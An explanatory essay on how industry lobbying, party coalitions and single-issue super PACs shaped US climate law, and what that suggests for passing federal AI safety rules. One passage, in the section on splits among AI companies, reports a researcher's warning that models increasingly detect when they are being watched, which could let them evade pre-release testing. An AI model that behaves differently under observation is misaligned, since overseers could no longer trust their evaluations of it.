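1. They used a prediction market, where people bet on whether the bill would become law, to estimate its chance of passing at each moment.
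2. They compared changes in that chance with companies' share prices. If a company's shares rose when the bill looked more likely to pass, investors expected the company to gain from it. If they fell, investors expected it to lose.
3. They compared these expected gains and losses with what each company spent. Companies with more at stake spent more, and lobbying by expected losers was more effective.
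4. They put the results into a game-theoretic model, in which companies lobby for their own benefit, and calculated the bill's chances with and without lobbying.

*Climate Undermined by Lobbying* (Fernandez, 2019) reports that the model gave the bill a 55% chance of becoming law without lobbying and a 42% chance with it. An earlier study had put the worldwide cost of losing the bill at $467 billion, so the 13-point drop implies an expected cost of about $60 billion. *Lobbying against key US climate regulation 'cost society $60bn', study finds* (Gabbatiss, 2019) lists Boeing, Marathon Oil, Walmart and Ford among the companies expected to lose from the bill, and General Electric among those expected to gain. *Waxman–Markey Lobbying Spending and Change in Firm Value*, published by EPIC, the University of Chicago institute where Rode works, reports that the expected winners outspent the expected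 losers.

The 13-point estimate is careful work, but it depends on the model and on how well bettors could judge the bill's chances in Congress. It also doesn't show that lobbying caused the bill to fail. Even if the estimate is exactly right, lobbying raised the chance of failure from 45% to 58%, so the bill would probably have failed anyway (a chance of more than 75%).

Meng and Rode suggest giving more free permits to the companies most opposed to a bill. Some evidence supports this. In *Forecasting the Cost to Firms of Climate Policy*, Meng calculated that Waxman-Markey would have cut the value of listed companies by $150 billion, but that industries entitled to free permits did better than similar industries that were not. However, a government that gives permits to polluters can't also sell them and return the proceeds to the public.

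### Companies that expected to win or lose

Meng and Rode could not say why the losers lobbied more effectively, but one reason they considered was that some companies organized together better than others. *Electric utilities and American climate policy* (Kim, Urpelainen and Yang, 2015) offers some support for this. It linked lobbying reports on all the major climate bills of 2009 and 2010 to the fuels that every American electric utility used. Utilities that relied on renewable energy or natural gas expected to gain from the bills and were much more likely to lobby individually, mostly for specific provisions that would benefit them. Coal-burning utilities worked through trade associations to stop any bill from passing.

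The opponents therefore shared an aim, while the supporters each wanted something different. That would explain why the supporters got less for their money, although the study covers only utilities and doesn't measure how effective their lobbying was. AI developers that favor safety rules could have the same problem if each lobbies mainly over which companies the rules cover.

Utilities still lobby both for and against climate action. *Corporate Climate Lobbying* (Leippold, Sautner and Yu, 2026) estimates that they spent about $251 million lobbying against it between 2001 and 2025, second only to oil and gas companies, which spent $262 million. Utilities also spent more lobbying for climate action than any other sector. Those that depended on coal and gas lobbied more against it, and those that relied heavily on nuclear power lobbied more for it.

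Lobbying reports rarely reveal which side a company took, so Leippold and colleagues inferred it from political donations by the company's executives or lobbyists. They counted lobbying spending as anti-climate if these people gave mostly to Republicans and as pro-climate if they gave mostly to Democrats. The results agree with other evidence on companies' positions, including an investor survey. But the method assumes that party and climate policy are linked, so it can't be used to measure how closely.

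A utility's position also depends on where it operates. *The home state effect*, by Meckling and Trachtman, found that the climate policies and politics of a utility's home state influenced its position on the Clean Power Plan, Obama's limits on power plant emissions. Companies regulated by a state have reason to stay on good terms with its government. Strong state laws can therefore change which companies support a federal one.

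### Where coal and oil companies gave

The coal industry became almost entirely Republican. Its donors gave $8.1 million in the 2010 cycle, more than twice their previous record, according to Louisville Public Media (2012). Oil Change International's *Follow the Money* gives a partial count of oil and gas donations for 2010. The figures for 1992 and 2024 come from Kirk's *The fossil fuel industry spent $219 million*. Kirk and Oil Change International, a campaign group, both criticize the industry, but Kirk's figures come from public election records.

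| Industry | Cycle | Share to Republicans | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oil and gas | 1990 | 63% | CleanTechnica |
| Oil and gas | 1992 | 66% | Kirk |
| Oil and gas | 2010, partial | 62% | Oil Change International |
| Oil and gas | 2018 | 88% | CleanTechnica |
| Oil and gas | 2024 | 88% | Kirk |
| Coal | 2012, to April | 89% | Louisville Public Media |
| Coal | 2024, to September | 98% | S&P Global |

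The low figure for 2010 may reflect companies seeking access to the Democrats, who then controlled both chambers of Congress. It does not prove that the industry's preferences stayed the same for twenty years and then suddenly changed.

Kirk also found that Democrats received about as much oil and gas money in 2024 as in 1992, while Republicans received about four times as much. The industry as a whole therefore kept supporting its Democratic allies and gave the additional money to Republicans. After the Supreme Court allowed unlimited independent spending in 2010, the industry's spending outside candidates' own campaigns grew from $2 million to more than $150 million in four presidential cycles.

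Coal is a good example of an industry facing hostile regulation. Obama had said in 2008 that his policy would bankrupt new coal plants, and the industry's donations rose sharply after he took office, peaking in 2012 at $23.5 million in inflation-adjusted dollars, according to S&P Global. Supporting the winning party in 2016 protected coal companies from new regulation, but coal employment still fell by 18% during Trump's first term because natural gas and renewable energy had become cheap.

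### Whether money follows votes

Critics of the oil industry often say that it buys votes in Congress, but it may instead be rewarding politicians who already agree with it. Goldberg, Marlon and colleagues (2020), in *Oil and gas companies invest in legislators that vote against the environment*, tried to separate these explanations by looking at whether the donations or the votes came first.

Researchers matched oil and gas donations from 1990 to 2018 with scores from the League of Conservation Voters, which rates members of Congress from 0 to 100 on their environmental votes. For each of 14 pairs of consecutive election cycles, they tested whether votes in the first cycle predicted donations in the second, and whether donations in the first predicted votes in the second.

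Votes predicted later donations in 13 of the 14 pairs. On average, a member whose score was 10 points lower received an additional $1,700 in the following cycle. The largest difference was $5,400, from 2014 to 2016. Donations predicted later votes in only two pairs. The average effect was statistically significant but tiny. An additional $10,000 in donations predicted a drop of about a tenth of a point in a member's score.

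The study is good evidence that the industry rewards politicians who support it, and weaker evidence that money has no influence. It includes only members who stayed in office, so it leaves out any politicians whom oil money helped to win or lose a seat. Members who already vote against every environmental bill can't vote against more of them, which makes the measured effect of money look smaller. The models also include only votes and donations, so they don't show whether companies were rewarding particular votes or simply giving more to Republicans.

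In finance, by contrast, Ferguson and colleagues found that money from banks predicted which Democrats later turned against Dodd-Frank. The two results are compatible, because money may make little difference to legislators whose party has taken a firm position but more to those whose party is divided or whose voters aren't paying attention.

### How states weakened their clean-energy laws

Companies can also recover after a law they opposed has passed. *Short Circuiting Policy*, by the political scientist Leah Stokes, follows clean-energy laws in Texas, Kansas, Arizona and Ohio over thirty years. Political scientists often expect a successful law to last because the people who benefit from it organize to defend it, a process they call policy feedback. Stokes argues that opponents can interrupt this process before the beneficiaries become strong enough to defend the law.

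Companies sometimes let a law pass because they underestimate it. Stokes calls the gap between what people expect from a law and what it actually does the "fog of enactment," according to UC Santa Barbara. Once utilities and fossil fuel companies understand what the law will cost them, they try to weaken it. They lobby legislators and regulators directly and also work through political parties, public opinion and the courts.

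Ohio's legislature passed a clean-energy law almost unanimously in 2008, froze the law's targets in 2014 and cut them sharply in 2019. Federal prosecutors later showed that the utility FirstEnergy had funded a $60 million bribery scheme behind the 2019 law, which also rescued two of the company's former nuclear plants. Kansas made its renewable energy requirement voluntary in 2015.

Stokes traces these fights in more detail than a national study could, but four states with major conflicts can't show how often such laws fail. The Breakthrough Institute's *Peering Through "The Fog of Enactment"* praises the book but finds it "at times a bit Manichean," dividing people too neatly into good and bad. Texas neglected its solar provisions, as Stokes describes, yet became the country's largest producer of wind power. Landowners and developers had a business worth defending even after state politicians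 lost interest in climate change.

### Money, party coalitions and neglected voters

Industry money is the most common explanation for the partisan divide over climate change, but it does not fully explain it. Fossil fuel companies had an obvious motive, and some funded groups that cast doubt on climate science. But oil companies already gave almost two-thirds of their donations to Republicans in 1990, and in 1997 Gallup still found no difference between the parties' voters on whether warming had begun. Guber's *A Cooling Climate for Change* (2013) also found similar splits over other environmental problems, including air pollution and the loss of tropical rainforests, an issue American oil companies had little reason to campaign about.

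In *Red, Green, and Blue* (2019), the political scientist David Karol argues that a party takes its positions from the organized groups and activists within it, and that politicians adapt when the mix of groups changes. Environmental activists became an important part of the Democratic coalition, while industries that disliked environmental rules became more closely tied to the Republicans. Politicians who had once crossed party lines changed their positions or lost influence, and voters followed later. This explains why Congress divided before voters did, and why voters in both parties moved. Money can still matter in this account, because companies are among the groups that form a coalition. But the account suggests that a donor gains more by becoming part of a party than by paying individual members of Congress for their votes.

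The sociologist Theda Skocpol puts more of the blame on reformers. In *Naming the Problem* (2013), she argues that the large environmental groups behind Waxman-Markey tried to pass it by bargaining with companies, and did too little to organize ordinary people in the states and districts where they needed votes. They won over BP and Duke Energy, but few voters understood the bill or expected to gain from it. Conservative activists, meanwhile, were threatening Republicans who considered compromise. In contrast, Skocpol writes, the campaign for health reform in the same Congress had a national network of local groups behind it. She favored returning the money from pollution permits to citizens, so they would have a reason to defend the law.

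Skocpol explains Waxman-Markey's weak support more convincingly than its defeat. Health reform had more popular organization behind it and still won no Republican votes in the Senate. It passed because Democrats briefly had 60 seats and nearly all of them wanted a bill. A better local campaign for the climate bill might have kept a few moderate Republicans negotiating, but the votes of senators from coal states would have been hard to change.

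Karol best explains why the parties separated, and Skocpol helps explain why the reformers had so little other support when that happened. Lobbying seems to have mattered most when the fight over a particular bill was close. This suggests that whether a party's activists come to demand opposition to AI safety rules may matter more than whether a wealthy donor changes parties.

### Polluters in both parties

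In *Carbon Captured* (2020), political scientist Matto Mildenberger compared the United States, Norway and Australia. He found that polluting industries had allies in both left-wing and right-wing parties. Business owners had influence on the right, and unions representing miners and industrial workers had influence on the left. This "double representation," as Mildenberger calls it, allowed polluters to weaken or delay climate policy regardless of who won an election.

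The 44 Democrats who voted against Waxman-Markey fit this description, as does Manchin. Since then, Democrats have lost most of their seats in coal country. This made the party more united on climate policy but removed many of the politicians who could have negotiated between the parties. A realignment can therefore make it easier for one party to pass a law, but the law then depends more on that party staying in power.

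### The subsidies of 2022 and their partial repeal

In the Inflation Reduction Act of August 2022, Democrats subsidized clean energy instead of making pollution more expensive. Most of the subsidies were tax credits for wind and solar power, nuclear plants, batteries and electric cars. Manchin, whose vote the Democrats needed in an evenly divided Senate, had already rejected a plan to penalize utilities that switched to clean power too slowly. The act passed through budget reconciliation, and no Republican in either chamber voted for it.

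The subsidies won over companies. *With Federal Aid on the Table, Utilities Shift to Embrace Climate Goals* (2022) lists American Electric Power and Southern Company, which had long relied on coal, among the large utilities that stood to benefit. The article also raises the question of whether the government was paying companies for things they would have done anyway.

Many supporters expected the money to protect the law politically. Companies announced new battery, solar and electric car factories across the country, with well over half of the planned investment in districts represented by Republicans. If policy feedback worked, those representatives would defend the subsidies once their constituents' jobs depended on them.

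Eighteen House Republicans wrote to the speaker in August 2024 to warn against a full repeal of the 2022 energy credits, and 21 signed a similar letter in March 2025. Republicans could lose only a few votes in the House and still pass a bill, so these members could have stopped the repeal by voting together against it. Yet in July 2025 almost all of them voted for President Trump's tax and spending bill, which repealed much of the 2022 program. Only two House Republicans voted against the final version.

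The new law ended the credit for buying an electric car after September 2025. It also ended credits for wind and solar projects that began construction more than a year after the law passed, unless they were operating by the end of 2027. Republican senators from Iowa and Alaska helped win that one-year grace period. Congress kept support for nuclear power, geothermal energy, battery storage and carbon capture, and extended a credit for biofuels.

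Money flowing to Republican districts gave the law some protection, but not enough to save its most important parts. The credits that survived had supporters within the Republican coalition, such as nuclear operators, ethanol producers and oil companies interested in carbon capture. Wind and solar had many Republican constituents too, but Trump had made opposing wind power a personal cause, and party leaders wanted the savings from cutting their credits to help pay for tax cuts.

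Climate Power's *Republicans Raked in $100 Million from Big Oil* offers a simpler explanation, noting that congressional Republicans had received more than $105 million from the oil and gas industry before they voted against its competitors. Climate Power is an advocacy group, and the timing of the donations doesn't prove that they changed the vote, especially since Goldberg and colleagues found that oil companies mostly reward existing allies. Republicans have also gone further than some of the industry wanted. In 2023, a Republican representative proposed repealing a fee on methane emissions even though several oil and gas companies supported the fee, according to Capital & Main's *The Heat 2024* (2024). The 2025 law postponed that fee until 2034.

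The repeal is an imperfect test, partly because it came early. Many of the factories were still plans or building sites, and people who expect a job are harder to organize than people who have one. Members of Congress also never had to vote on the energy credits alone, because the repeal was part of a package that included tax cuts their voters wanted.

The Senate's rules also made a large difference. Because subsidies affect the budget, Democrats could create them, and Republicans could repeal them, with a simple majority. A requirement to test AI models would bring few jobs to anyone's district, but removing it would usually take 60 votes in the Senate.

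## Who joins with whom over AI safety rules

Republican governors, Democratic senators, consumer advocates and conservative populists have together kept Congress from overriding state AI laws. They had different reasons, and they have not agreed on a federal law of their own. The prospects for safety rules depend partly on which of these groups stay free to work with both parties.

### How a group becomes part of a party

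*A Theory of Political Parties* (2012), by Kathleen Bawn and colleagues, defines a party as a coalition of interest groups and activists who want to use government for their own goals, whereas an older view treats parties as teams of politicians who adopt whatever positions will win elections. No group can elect a president or a Congress alone, so several groups combine, and each gets its main demands into a shared program. The groups enforce that program mainly through nominations, because a candidate who rejects an important group's demands will struggle to find the endorsements, money and volunteers needed to win a primary.

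The groups don't have to share goals. Gun owners and opponents of abortion can belong to the same party as long as neither group much minds the policies the other gets.

McCarty and Schickler (2018), in *On the Theory of Parties*, explain why such alliances ought to be fragile. Suppose groups A and B together outvote group C. C can usually tempt one of them away with a better offer, and whichever group is then left out can do the same. In practice, groups reduce this uncertainty by keeping the same partners over many elections. Intellectuals also help by developing ideologies that make a particular combination of demands seem natural. But McCarty and Schickler think the theory gives too little weight to politicians and voters. It failed to predict that Obama and Trump would win their parties' nominations.

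David Karol, whose later book explains the parties' split over the environment, gives politicians a larger role as managers of the coalition. In *Party Position Change in American Politics*, Karol (2009) describes three ways in which a party changes its position:

- **Keeping a group.** A group already in the party changes its demands, and politicians follow. Democrats became more skeptical of free trade after labor unions did.
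- **Adding a group.** The party takes in a new group and adopts its demands, as Republicans did with opponents of abortion and gun control.
- **Looking for voters.** Politicians try out a new position on an issue that no organized group in the party cares much about. Karol uses defense spending and fiscal policy as examples.

Politicians can most easily drop a position they adopted only to attract voters, because no group inside the party will punish them for it. Karol also finds that sitting politicians who change their positions account for more of a party's shift than scholars had thought. Congress could therefore shift on AI safety without many members losing their seats.

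Members of a party coalition accept losses on some issues because they expect to gain on others over many years. A coalition for a single bill requires much less of its members, who only have to prefer the bill to existing law and can stop cooperating after the vote. It can therefore include groups that would never share a party, but they have no continuing duty to help each other.

### What each group wants

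Few of the groups interested in AI have had to bargain over a federal law yet, so this table's last column is inferred from their priorities.

| Group | Main aim | What it might accept in return |
|---|---|---|
| Investors and companies that want light national rules | One federal standard that overrides state laws, without licensing | Disclosure duties and child-safety rules |
| Anthropic and others that want safety rules | Binding duties for the largest developers | Preemption, if the federal rules are strong enough |
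| Religious and populist conservatives | Protection of children and limits on the power of large tech companies | Federal rules that leave states free to go further |
| Unions | Job protection and a say in how employers use AI | Faster adoption, in return for jobs and training |
| Parents' groups | Limits on what chatbots and platforms can do with minors | Preemption that exempts child-safety laws |
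| State officials | Authority to write and enforce their own laws | A federal floor |
| Safety researchers | Testing, outside audits and the power to halt a model | Exemptions for small developers, and perhaps preemption |
| Opponents of data centers | Local control, lower electricity bills, less noise and water use | Companies paying for their own power, or building elsewhere |

Several of these groups could get what they want from a law that does nothing about catastrophic risk. For example, the federal bill that Trump asked for in December 2025 would spare state laws on child safety and data centers, which would give parents' groups, many conservatives and local opponents of data centers much of what they want. That would split the coalition, and safety researchers would get nothing and lose their most numerous allies.

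Unions are allies on AI safety rules, but they are divided. Construction unions gain work from data centers, while actors and writers fear that AI will replace them. The actors' union SAG-AFTRA supported California's SB 1047. In March 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez announced a bill to halt new AI data centers nationwide. The bill could appeal to some union members but take construction work away from others.

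Populist conservatives want to restrain the tech companies, but they don't necessarily want a new federal agency to do it. Steve Bannon, a former Trump adviser, has urged Republicans to give AI more attention. *Democrats see AI hate as winning issue heading into 2028* (Mills and Curi, 2026) describes Florida's Republican governor, Ron DeSantis, as among the loudest supporters of state regulation. Both men could help defeat preemption, but neither would obviously support a national system of audits.

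Safety researchers have few voters behind them. Their main asset is expertise, which helped small advocacy groups when rules were written after Dodd-Frank. They also care about provisions that most other groups know little about, such as what an auditor may inspect. This makes the provisions easy to add to a bill, because they rarely conflict with what the researchers' allies want, but also easy to drop when bargaining gets difficult.

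### The votes on data centers

Data centers face the broadest local opposition. *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (Trapnell, 2026) lists 41 local measures on the ballot in November 2026, including 21 in Ohio and seven in Illinois. Voters in Granville, Piqua and three other Ohio communities banned all data centers. Four more communities, including Defiance and Conneaut, banned those that use more than 25 megawatts. Opponents presumably put these measures on the ballot where they were already organized, so the results may exaggerate opposition elsewhere. But in an October poll by Bowling Green State University, 71% of Ohioans favored a temporary ban on new construction.

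The opponents of data centers form a coalition with different complaints. Some object to noise and the loss of land. *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (Mahoney, 2026) emphasizes electricity bills and pollution, and describes a years-long fight by Black environmental organizers. In Texas, tax breaks were a major complaint. Senator-elect James Talarico wants to end a sales tax exemption for data centers that could cost the state about $3.3 billion. In *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost* (Ruddock, 2026), an organizer in El Paso says rural voters resented officials who closed schools for lack of money while giving billions to data centers.

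Democrats gained most visibly from the data center issue. Sherrod Brown, who won a Senate seat in Ohio, called his Republican opponent "the face of data centers." Republicans used the issue too. In Colorado, a political committee funded by Trump's super PAC attacked a Democrat for supporting data centers, according to *Trump's AI stance is politically toxic* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026).

These voters are potential allies for safety advocates, but they have a different goal. Fewer data centers could slow AI development somewhat by limiting developers' computing power. But a company can meet most local objections by moving the data center to another county or paying for its own power plant, and neither step would make its models safer.

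### The 99–1 vote of July 2025

The Republican budget bill that passed the House in May 2025 would have barred states from regulating AI for ten years. The Senate's version would have required states that wanted certain broadband grants to stop enforcing their AI laws. According to Reason, the Senate's parliamentarian, who advises on its rules, allowed the provision into the bill after its sponsors specified that it would not put all $42 billion of an existing broadband program at risk.

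The ban was a top priority for Microsoft and Meta, and Trump's technology advisers Michael Kratsios and David Sacks also supported it, according to Bloomberg Government's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump's Tax Bill* (2025). Opponents included more than 260 state legislators from all 50 states, 40 state attorneys general and 17 Republican governors. Opponents outside government ranged from the conservative Heritage Foundation to the left-leaning Center for American Progress, according to *Ted Cruz plan to punish states that regulate AI shot down*.

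Their reasons varied widely:

- Senator Marsha Blackburn wanted to protect state laws on recording artists, an important constituency in Tennessee, and on child sexual abuse material.
- Senator Rand Paul, a Kentucky Republican, considered the ban federal overreach that would stop states from experimenting.
- Senator Maria Cantwell, a Washington Democrat, defended state laws on robocalls, deepfakes and self-driving cars in The Star's *US Senate strikes AI regulation ban from Trump megabill* (2025).
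- Arkansas Governor Sarah Huckabee Sanders, a Republican, wanted to protect children.
- The state legislators warned about scams and discrimination by algorithms, according to StateScoop.

These reasons had little to do with safety rules for frontier models, which no state had yet enacted. The vote left California and New York free to pass their safety laws later, but it was not a vote for such laws.

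Cantwell and Blackburn had been working together since at least June 18, when they held an online discussion with their states' attorneys general, one a Democrat and the other a Republican, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*. The partnership nearly broke down when Blackburn accepted a compromise from Senator Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican behind the Senate version. Cruz offered a ban of only five years, with exceptions for laws that protected children and artists, as long as those laws put no "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI. Blackburn withdrew from the deal a day later, citing problems with the wording.

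Cantwell called the compromise "Section 230 on steroids," according to IAPP's *US Senate abandons proposed state AI law as compromise falls through*. Section 230 is the federal law that protects online platforms from most lawsuits over what their users post. She meant that AI companies could use the burden test to fight almost any state law in court.

After the deal collapsed, Blackburn and Cantwell jointly sponsored the amendment to remove the ban, with support from Republican Susan Collins and Democrat Ed Markey. The Senate passed the amendment around 4:30 a.m. on July 1. Cruz blamed the result on China, Governor Newsom, a teachers' union leader and left-wing groups, but not on the many Republican officials who had also objected, according to PBS's *Senate pulls AI regulatory ban from GOP bill after complaints from states*.

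Far fewer senators opposed the ban than voted to remove it. Even Cruz voted to remove it, presumably because the ban had already lost. The only senator to vote against removing it, Thom Tillis of North Carolina, also opposed the larger budget bill. If Blackburn had still supported the compromise, a vote on it would have been much closer and might have gone the other way.

Threats to the whole budget bill also mattered. Representative Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Georgia Republican, had threatened to vote against it if the ban stayed in, according to CNN's *US Senate votes to strike controversial AI regulation moratorium* (2025). A small group can have a lot of influence when its party needs every vote for something else.

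### Blocking a ban and passing a law

Senators who prefer the existing law for different reasons can block a proposal together, but passing one takes about 60 senators who prefer the same text to the existing law. Paul and Markey could vote together against a federal ban on state rules because it would have taken away something each valued. A federal audit requirement would probably divide them, because it would add regulation, which Markey wanted, and expand federal power, which Paul objected to.

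In a hypothetical Senate, 30 members want strong federal safety rules, 25 care mainly about protecting children, 25 want to leave AI to the states, and 20 want light national rules that override state law. A bill that only bans state AI laws would win just the last group and lose 80 to 20. A strong safety bill with added protections for children would get 55 votes, five short of the 60 needed to overcome a filibuster. Its sponsors could win over some of the last group by making the bill override state law, but they might then lose supporters who rely on strict state laws.

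The actual Senate is more complicated than this, and its members can change their minds. But events after July 2025 followed a similar pattern. Trahan recounts that the White House tried to put the ban into a defense bill and failed again. Opponents of preemption had now won twice, but Congress still had not passed a safety law. The best sign of a coalition that could pass one is the FRONTIER Act, which Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced in the summer of 2026 with Jay Obernolte, a California Republican.

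### The split among AI companies

Companies that want light rules often argue that the United States is in a race with China. In proposals to the Trump administration in March 2025, OpenAI warned that the Chinese Communist Party was "determined to overtake us by 2030," and Google wrote that policy decisions would determine the outcome of a global competition. On this view, a rule that delays American models by several months could give China the lead in a technology with major military uses.

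In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Abiri (2025) objects that giving up safeguards permanently makes little sense when the lead it gains is temporary. The performance gap between the best American and Chinese models fell from nine percent to two percent in thirteen months. The same figures could support the opposite conclusion, since a short delay is more dangerous when the lead is small. Abiri's argument that well-designed rules need not slow innovation is more useful, but much of the research behind it concerns environmental regulation. Whether the China argument justifies weaker rules depends on how much delay a particular rule would cause, and a requirement to report accidents should cause very little.

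In September 2026, several AI leaders called for slower development. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote that companies must slow the pace at which they improve their models. He cited a recent incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Musk replied, "Dario is right." Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed, but added that pacing did not mean stopping and that progress would remain rapid. Hashim and colleagues write that the leaders of all the major AI companies called for a slowdown and urgent federal legislation, which Trump rejected.

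Nearly everyone in the industry wants federal legislation, including the funders of Leading the Future, the super PAC that wants light rules. But they disagree about what the law should require and which state laws it should override. OpenAI's leaders were in a sense on both sides, since its chief executive called for slower development while its president, Greg Brockman, was one of the super PAC's main funders.

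Some researchers thought company leaders had not gone far enough. Dan Selsam, who works on improving models at OpenAI, warned that careful pacing would not adequately limit the long-term risk, because models can increasingly detect when they are being watched. If Selsam is right, a law that relies on testing before release may miss the most dangerous behavior. This disagreement between company leaders and their own technical staff could become more important than the one between companies.

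Because of these statements, politicians who support safety rules can now quote the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic, as well as the largest donor to Republicans. But the leaders have not yet had to accept a specific bill that would delay their next model.

### Whether companies want rules to shut out rivals

Regulatory capture means that an industry or its largest companies shape regulation for their own benefit. Rules can protect large companies because the cost of complying is often similar for companies of any size. A $5 million testing program is a small expense for a developer with revenues of $10 billion but could bankrupt a start-up. A large company can gain from a rule that costs it money if the rule costs its rivals more relative to their size.

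In September 2026, Sacks, a venture capitalist, wrote that Amodei and Altman should slow down without asking permission if their unreleased models were frightening enough. He said that demanding their preferred rules as a condition of slowing down would look like "blackmail," and that failing to act alone would show that their appeal was "just another bid for regulatory capture" or an election stunt. Vice President JD Vance similarly told people who thought they were building Frankenstein to stop.

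Sacks has a point that a company can delay its own model, and that doing so would make its warnings more believable. But a company that slows down alone loses customers and staff to competitors, and does little about the danger if those competitors carry on. If the leading developers agreed to slow down together, they would risk breaking antitrust law, and the agreement would not bind a company that refused to sign. A law could solve both problems, so asking for one is consistent with sincere concern.

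Positions on SB 1047 also count against the simplest version of the charge, that safety rules mainly protect the largest developers. Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed the bill, while Musk, whose AI company was then a newcomer, supported it. SB 53 also spares most start-ups from its heavier duties.

The charge is more plausible for some other rules. A licensing system would favor companies that can afford lawyers and wait months for approval. Developers of open models, which anyone can download and change, would struggle to meet any requirement to monitor or shut down every copy. A large company might also support a weak federal law to override stricter state ones. Capture would then produce too little regulation rather than too much.

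A rule can be good even if some of its supporters back it out of self-interest. The economist Bruce Yandle gives the example of a ban on Sunday liquor sales. Baptists support it on moral grounds, and bootleggers support it because it removes their legal competition. The bootleggers' motive doesn't determine whether the ban is good for the town. Still, the utilities' lobbying on climate bills suggests that safety advocates who work with Anthropic need to watch which provisions it fights hardest for.

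### The contest over Democratic policy before 2028

Democrats now talk about AI far more than they did a year ago. The research firm Upswing analyzed nearly 30,000 posts on X and 3,868 press releases associated with 21 possible Democratic presidential candidates. Between January and mid-October 2026, the possible candidates nearly quadrupled their mentions of technology on X and nearly tripled them in press releases, making technology the second most common topic after jobs and the economy. Upswing did the work for Reset Tech, a nonprofit that campaigns for regulation, but the counts themselves are probably reliable.

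Mills and Curi report that the mentions in press releases concentrated most on data centers and phone bans in schools. A candidate could make both central to a campaign without taking any position on catastrophic risk. That leaves groups with different priorities competing to set Democratic AI policy.

One camp worries mainly about economic power. Sanders warned in October 2025 that AI and automation could eliminate nearly 100 million American jobs over a decade, and House progressives have drafted a resolution against government bailouts for AI companies. Trahan speaks for another camp, which wants to begin with catastrophic risk. She thinks the safety and transparency requirements that once seemed the most Democrats could hope for are now the minimum. But she writes that voters want to know who will be liable for harm and whether their jobs will survive, so even advocates of safety rules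 expect to need a broader program.

Campaign strategists are looking for the message that works best. Tomorrow Together, a Democratic group that spent $6.5 million supporting pro-regulation candidates in the midterms, announced a $1.1 million research project ten days after the election, according to ABC News' *Democratic political group launches new push to shape AI agenda* (2026). Maddie Kriger, the group's chief program officer, said it also wanted to be ready in case worse AI incidents occurred in the next year.

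In Karol's terms, the Democrats seem to be trying to win voters more than responding to a group already in the party. Unions and environmentalists have belonged to the Democratic coalition for decades and can hurt a candidate who ignores jobs or data centers. No comparably large group inside the party demands audits of frontier models. If that stays true, a Democratic president could keep promises to unions and to towns that oppose data centers while neglecting safety rules. Safety advocates could reduce that risk by persuading an established group to adopt their demands, though Republicans might then find the rules harder to support.

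### How typical the American line-up is

*Meeting the Coming Wave* (Chueri and Törnberg, 2026) compares how parties in 33 national parliaments, including the US Congress, talk about AI and work. The researchers collected about 1.5 million speeches from January 2023 to April 2026, searched them for terms related to AI and automation, and used a language model to pick out 5,317 that concerned work. The model then recorded whether each speech described AI as a threat or an opportunity for workers and what response it proposed. It was 97.8% accurate at identifying speeches about AI and work when checked against 538 speeches that a person had classified.

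More than half of the proposed responses (55%) involved investing in AI or encouraging its use. Regulation and restrictions made up 22%, training 21%, and compensation for workers only 2%. Parties differed most over whether AI was good for workers. Among speeches that took a clear view, about nine in ten from the radical left described AI as a threat, while 80% to 86% from liberal, conservative, Christian democratic and radical-right parties described it as an opportunity. Social democrats mentioned threats and opportunities about equally, but on balance still favored adoption.

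Republican leaders who promote AI resemble right-wing parties in other countries, and Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez resemble the radical left. But Sanders has to share a coalition with Democrats who want the industry to grow, whereas in most parliaments these views belong to separate parties. As a result, some of the conflict that other countries settle between parties takes place within the Democratic coalition.

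Populist conservatives such as Greene and Bannon fit the pattern less well. Radical-right parties abroad often attract workers whose jobs are at risk from automation, but Chueri and Törnberg find that these parties talk about AI much like the mainstream right does. American populists may be a real exception, or they may just be easier to notice, because members of Congress can defy their party leaders more freely than members of most parliaments. A few dissenters would also hardly change a party's average.

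The study provides only indirect evidence about safety rules. It leaves out speeches about AI that don't concern work, and the calls for regulation it includes most often concern copyright and the protection of creative work and the media. It mostly covers lower houses, so the senators who voted on the state-law ban are probably not in it. It ends in April 2026, before the campaign in which Democrats made AI a major theme.

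The researchers found that parties in government were more likely than opposition parties to describe AI as an opportunity and to favor investment, even after accounting for ideology, country and year. They don't claim that taking office causes the difference. But a governing party is responsible for economic growth and national strategy, so a Democratic president elected in 2028 would have more reason than today's Democratic candidates to want the AI industry to succeed.

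## What single-issue donors can and cannot buy

A single-issue donor is a person or committee that rewards and punishes politicians of both parties for their position on one issue. Gun owners and supporters of Israel built the best-known American examples. Fairshake, the crypto industry's super PAC, is the most expensive example of the 2020s, and some of its backers copied it for AI in August 2025.

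A single-issue donor needs enough politicians in both parties to think that opposing it is dangerous, but it doesn't need either party to win. *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared* (Sataua, 2026) reports that AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats in the 2026 elections. The results gave politicians less to fear than that sum suggests.

### How a threat works without any spending

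Suppose a senator is thinking about sponsoring an AI safety bill. Few voters would notice, so sponsoring it would raise the senator's chance of re-election by only 0.2 percentage points. A super PAC has promised to oppose the bill's sponsors, but it can afford only one $10 million campaign, which would lower the target's chance of re-election by 6 points. If 20 senators sponsor the bill and the super PAC picks one at random, each faces a 5% chance of a 6-point loss, or an expected loss of 0.3 points. That exceeds the 0.2-point gain, so a senator who cares only about re-election won't sponsor the bill. If all 20 reason this way, none of them sponsors it, and the super PAC doesn't have to spend the $10 million.

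A lone sponsor would certainly be targeted and would lose the full 6 points. With more than 30 sponsors, the expected loss for each falls below 0.2 points and the threat no longer deters them. The first politician to act therefore takes by far the greatest risk, and one reason to recruit many sponsors is to protect each of them.

The threat also weakens if hostile advertising moves fewer votes than politicians assumed, if voters start to reward sponsors, or if another donor promises to defend sponsors. In the example with 20 sponsors, a campaign that reduced its target's support by 3 points instead of 6 would deter nobody. Real senators also care about what a bill does, so some would sponsor it even if doing so hurt them politically.

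In *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war* (Rogelberg, 2026), Adam Kovacevich, a former Google executive who runs the technology trade group Chamber of Progress, said the AI super PACs' strategy includes helping friends and hurting opponents, but also "sending a signal to other politicians." The industry is signaling that it will target anyone who pushes for AI regulation without consulting it, while the safety side is signaling that it will support them.

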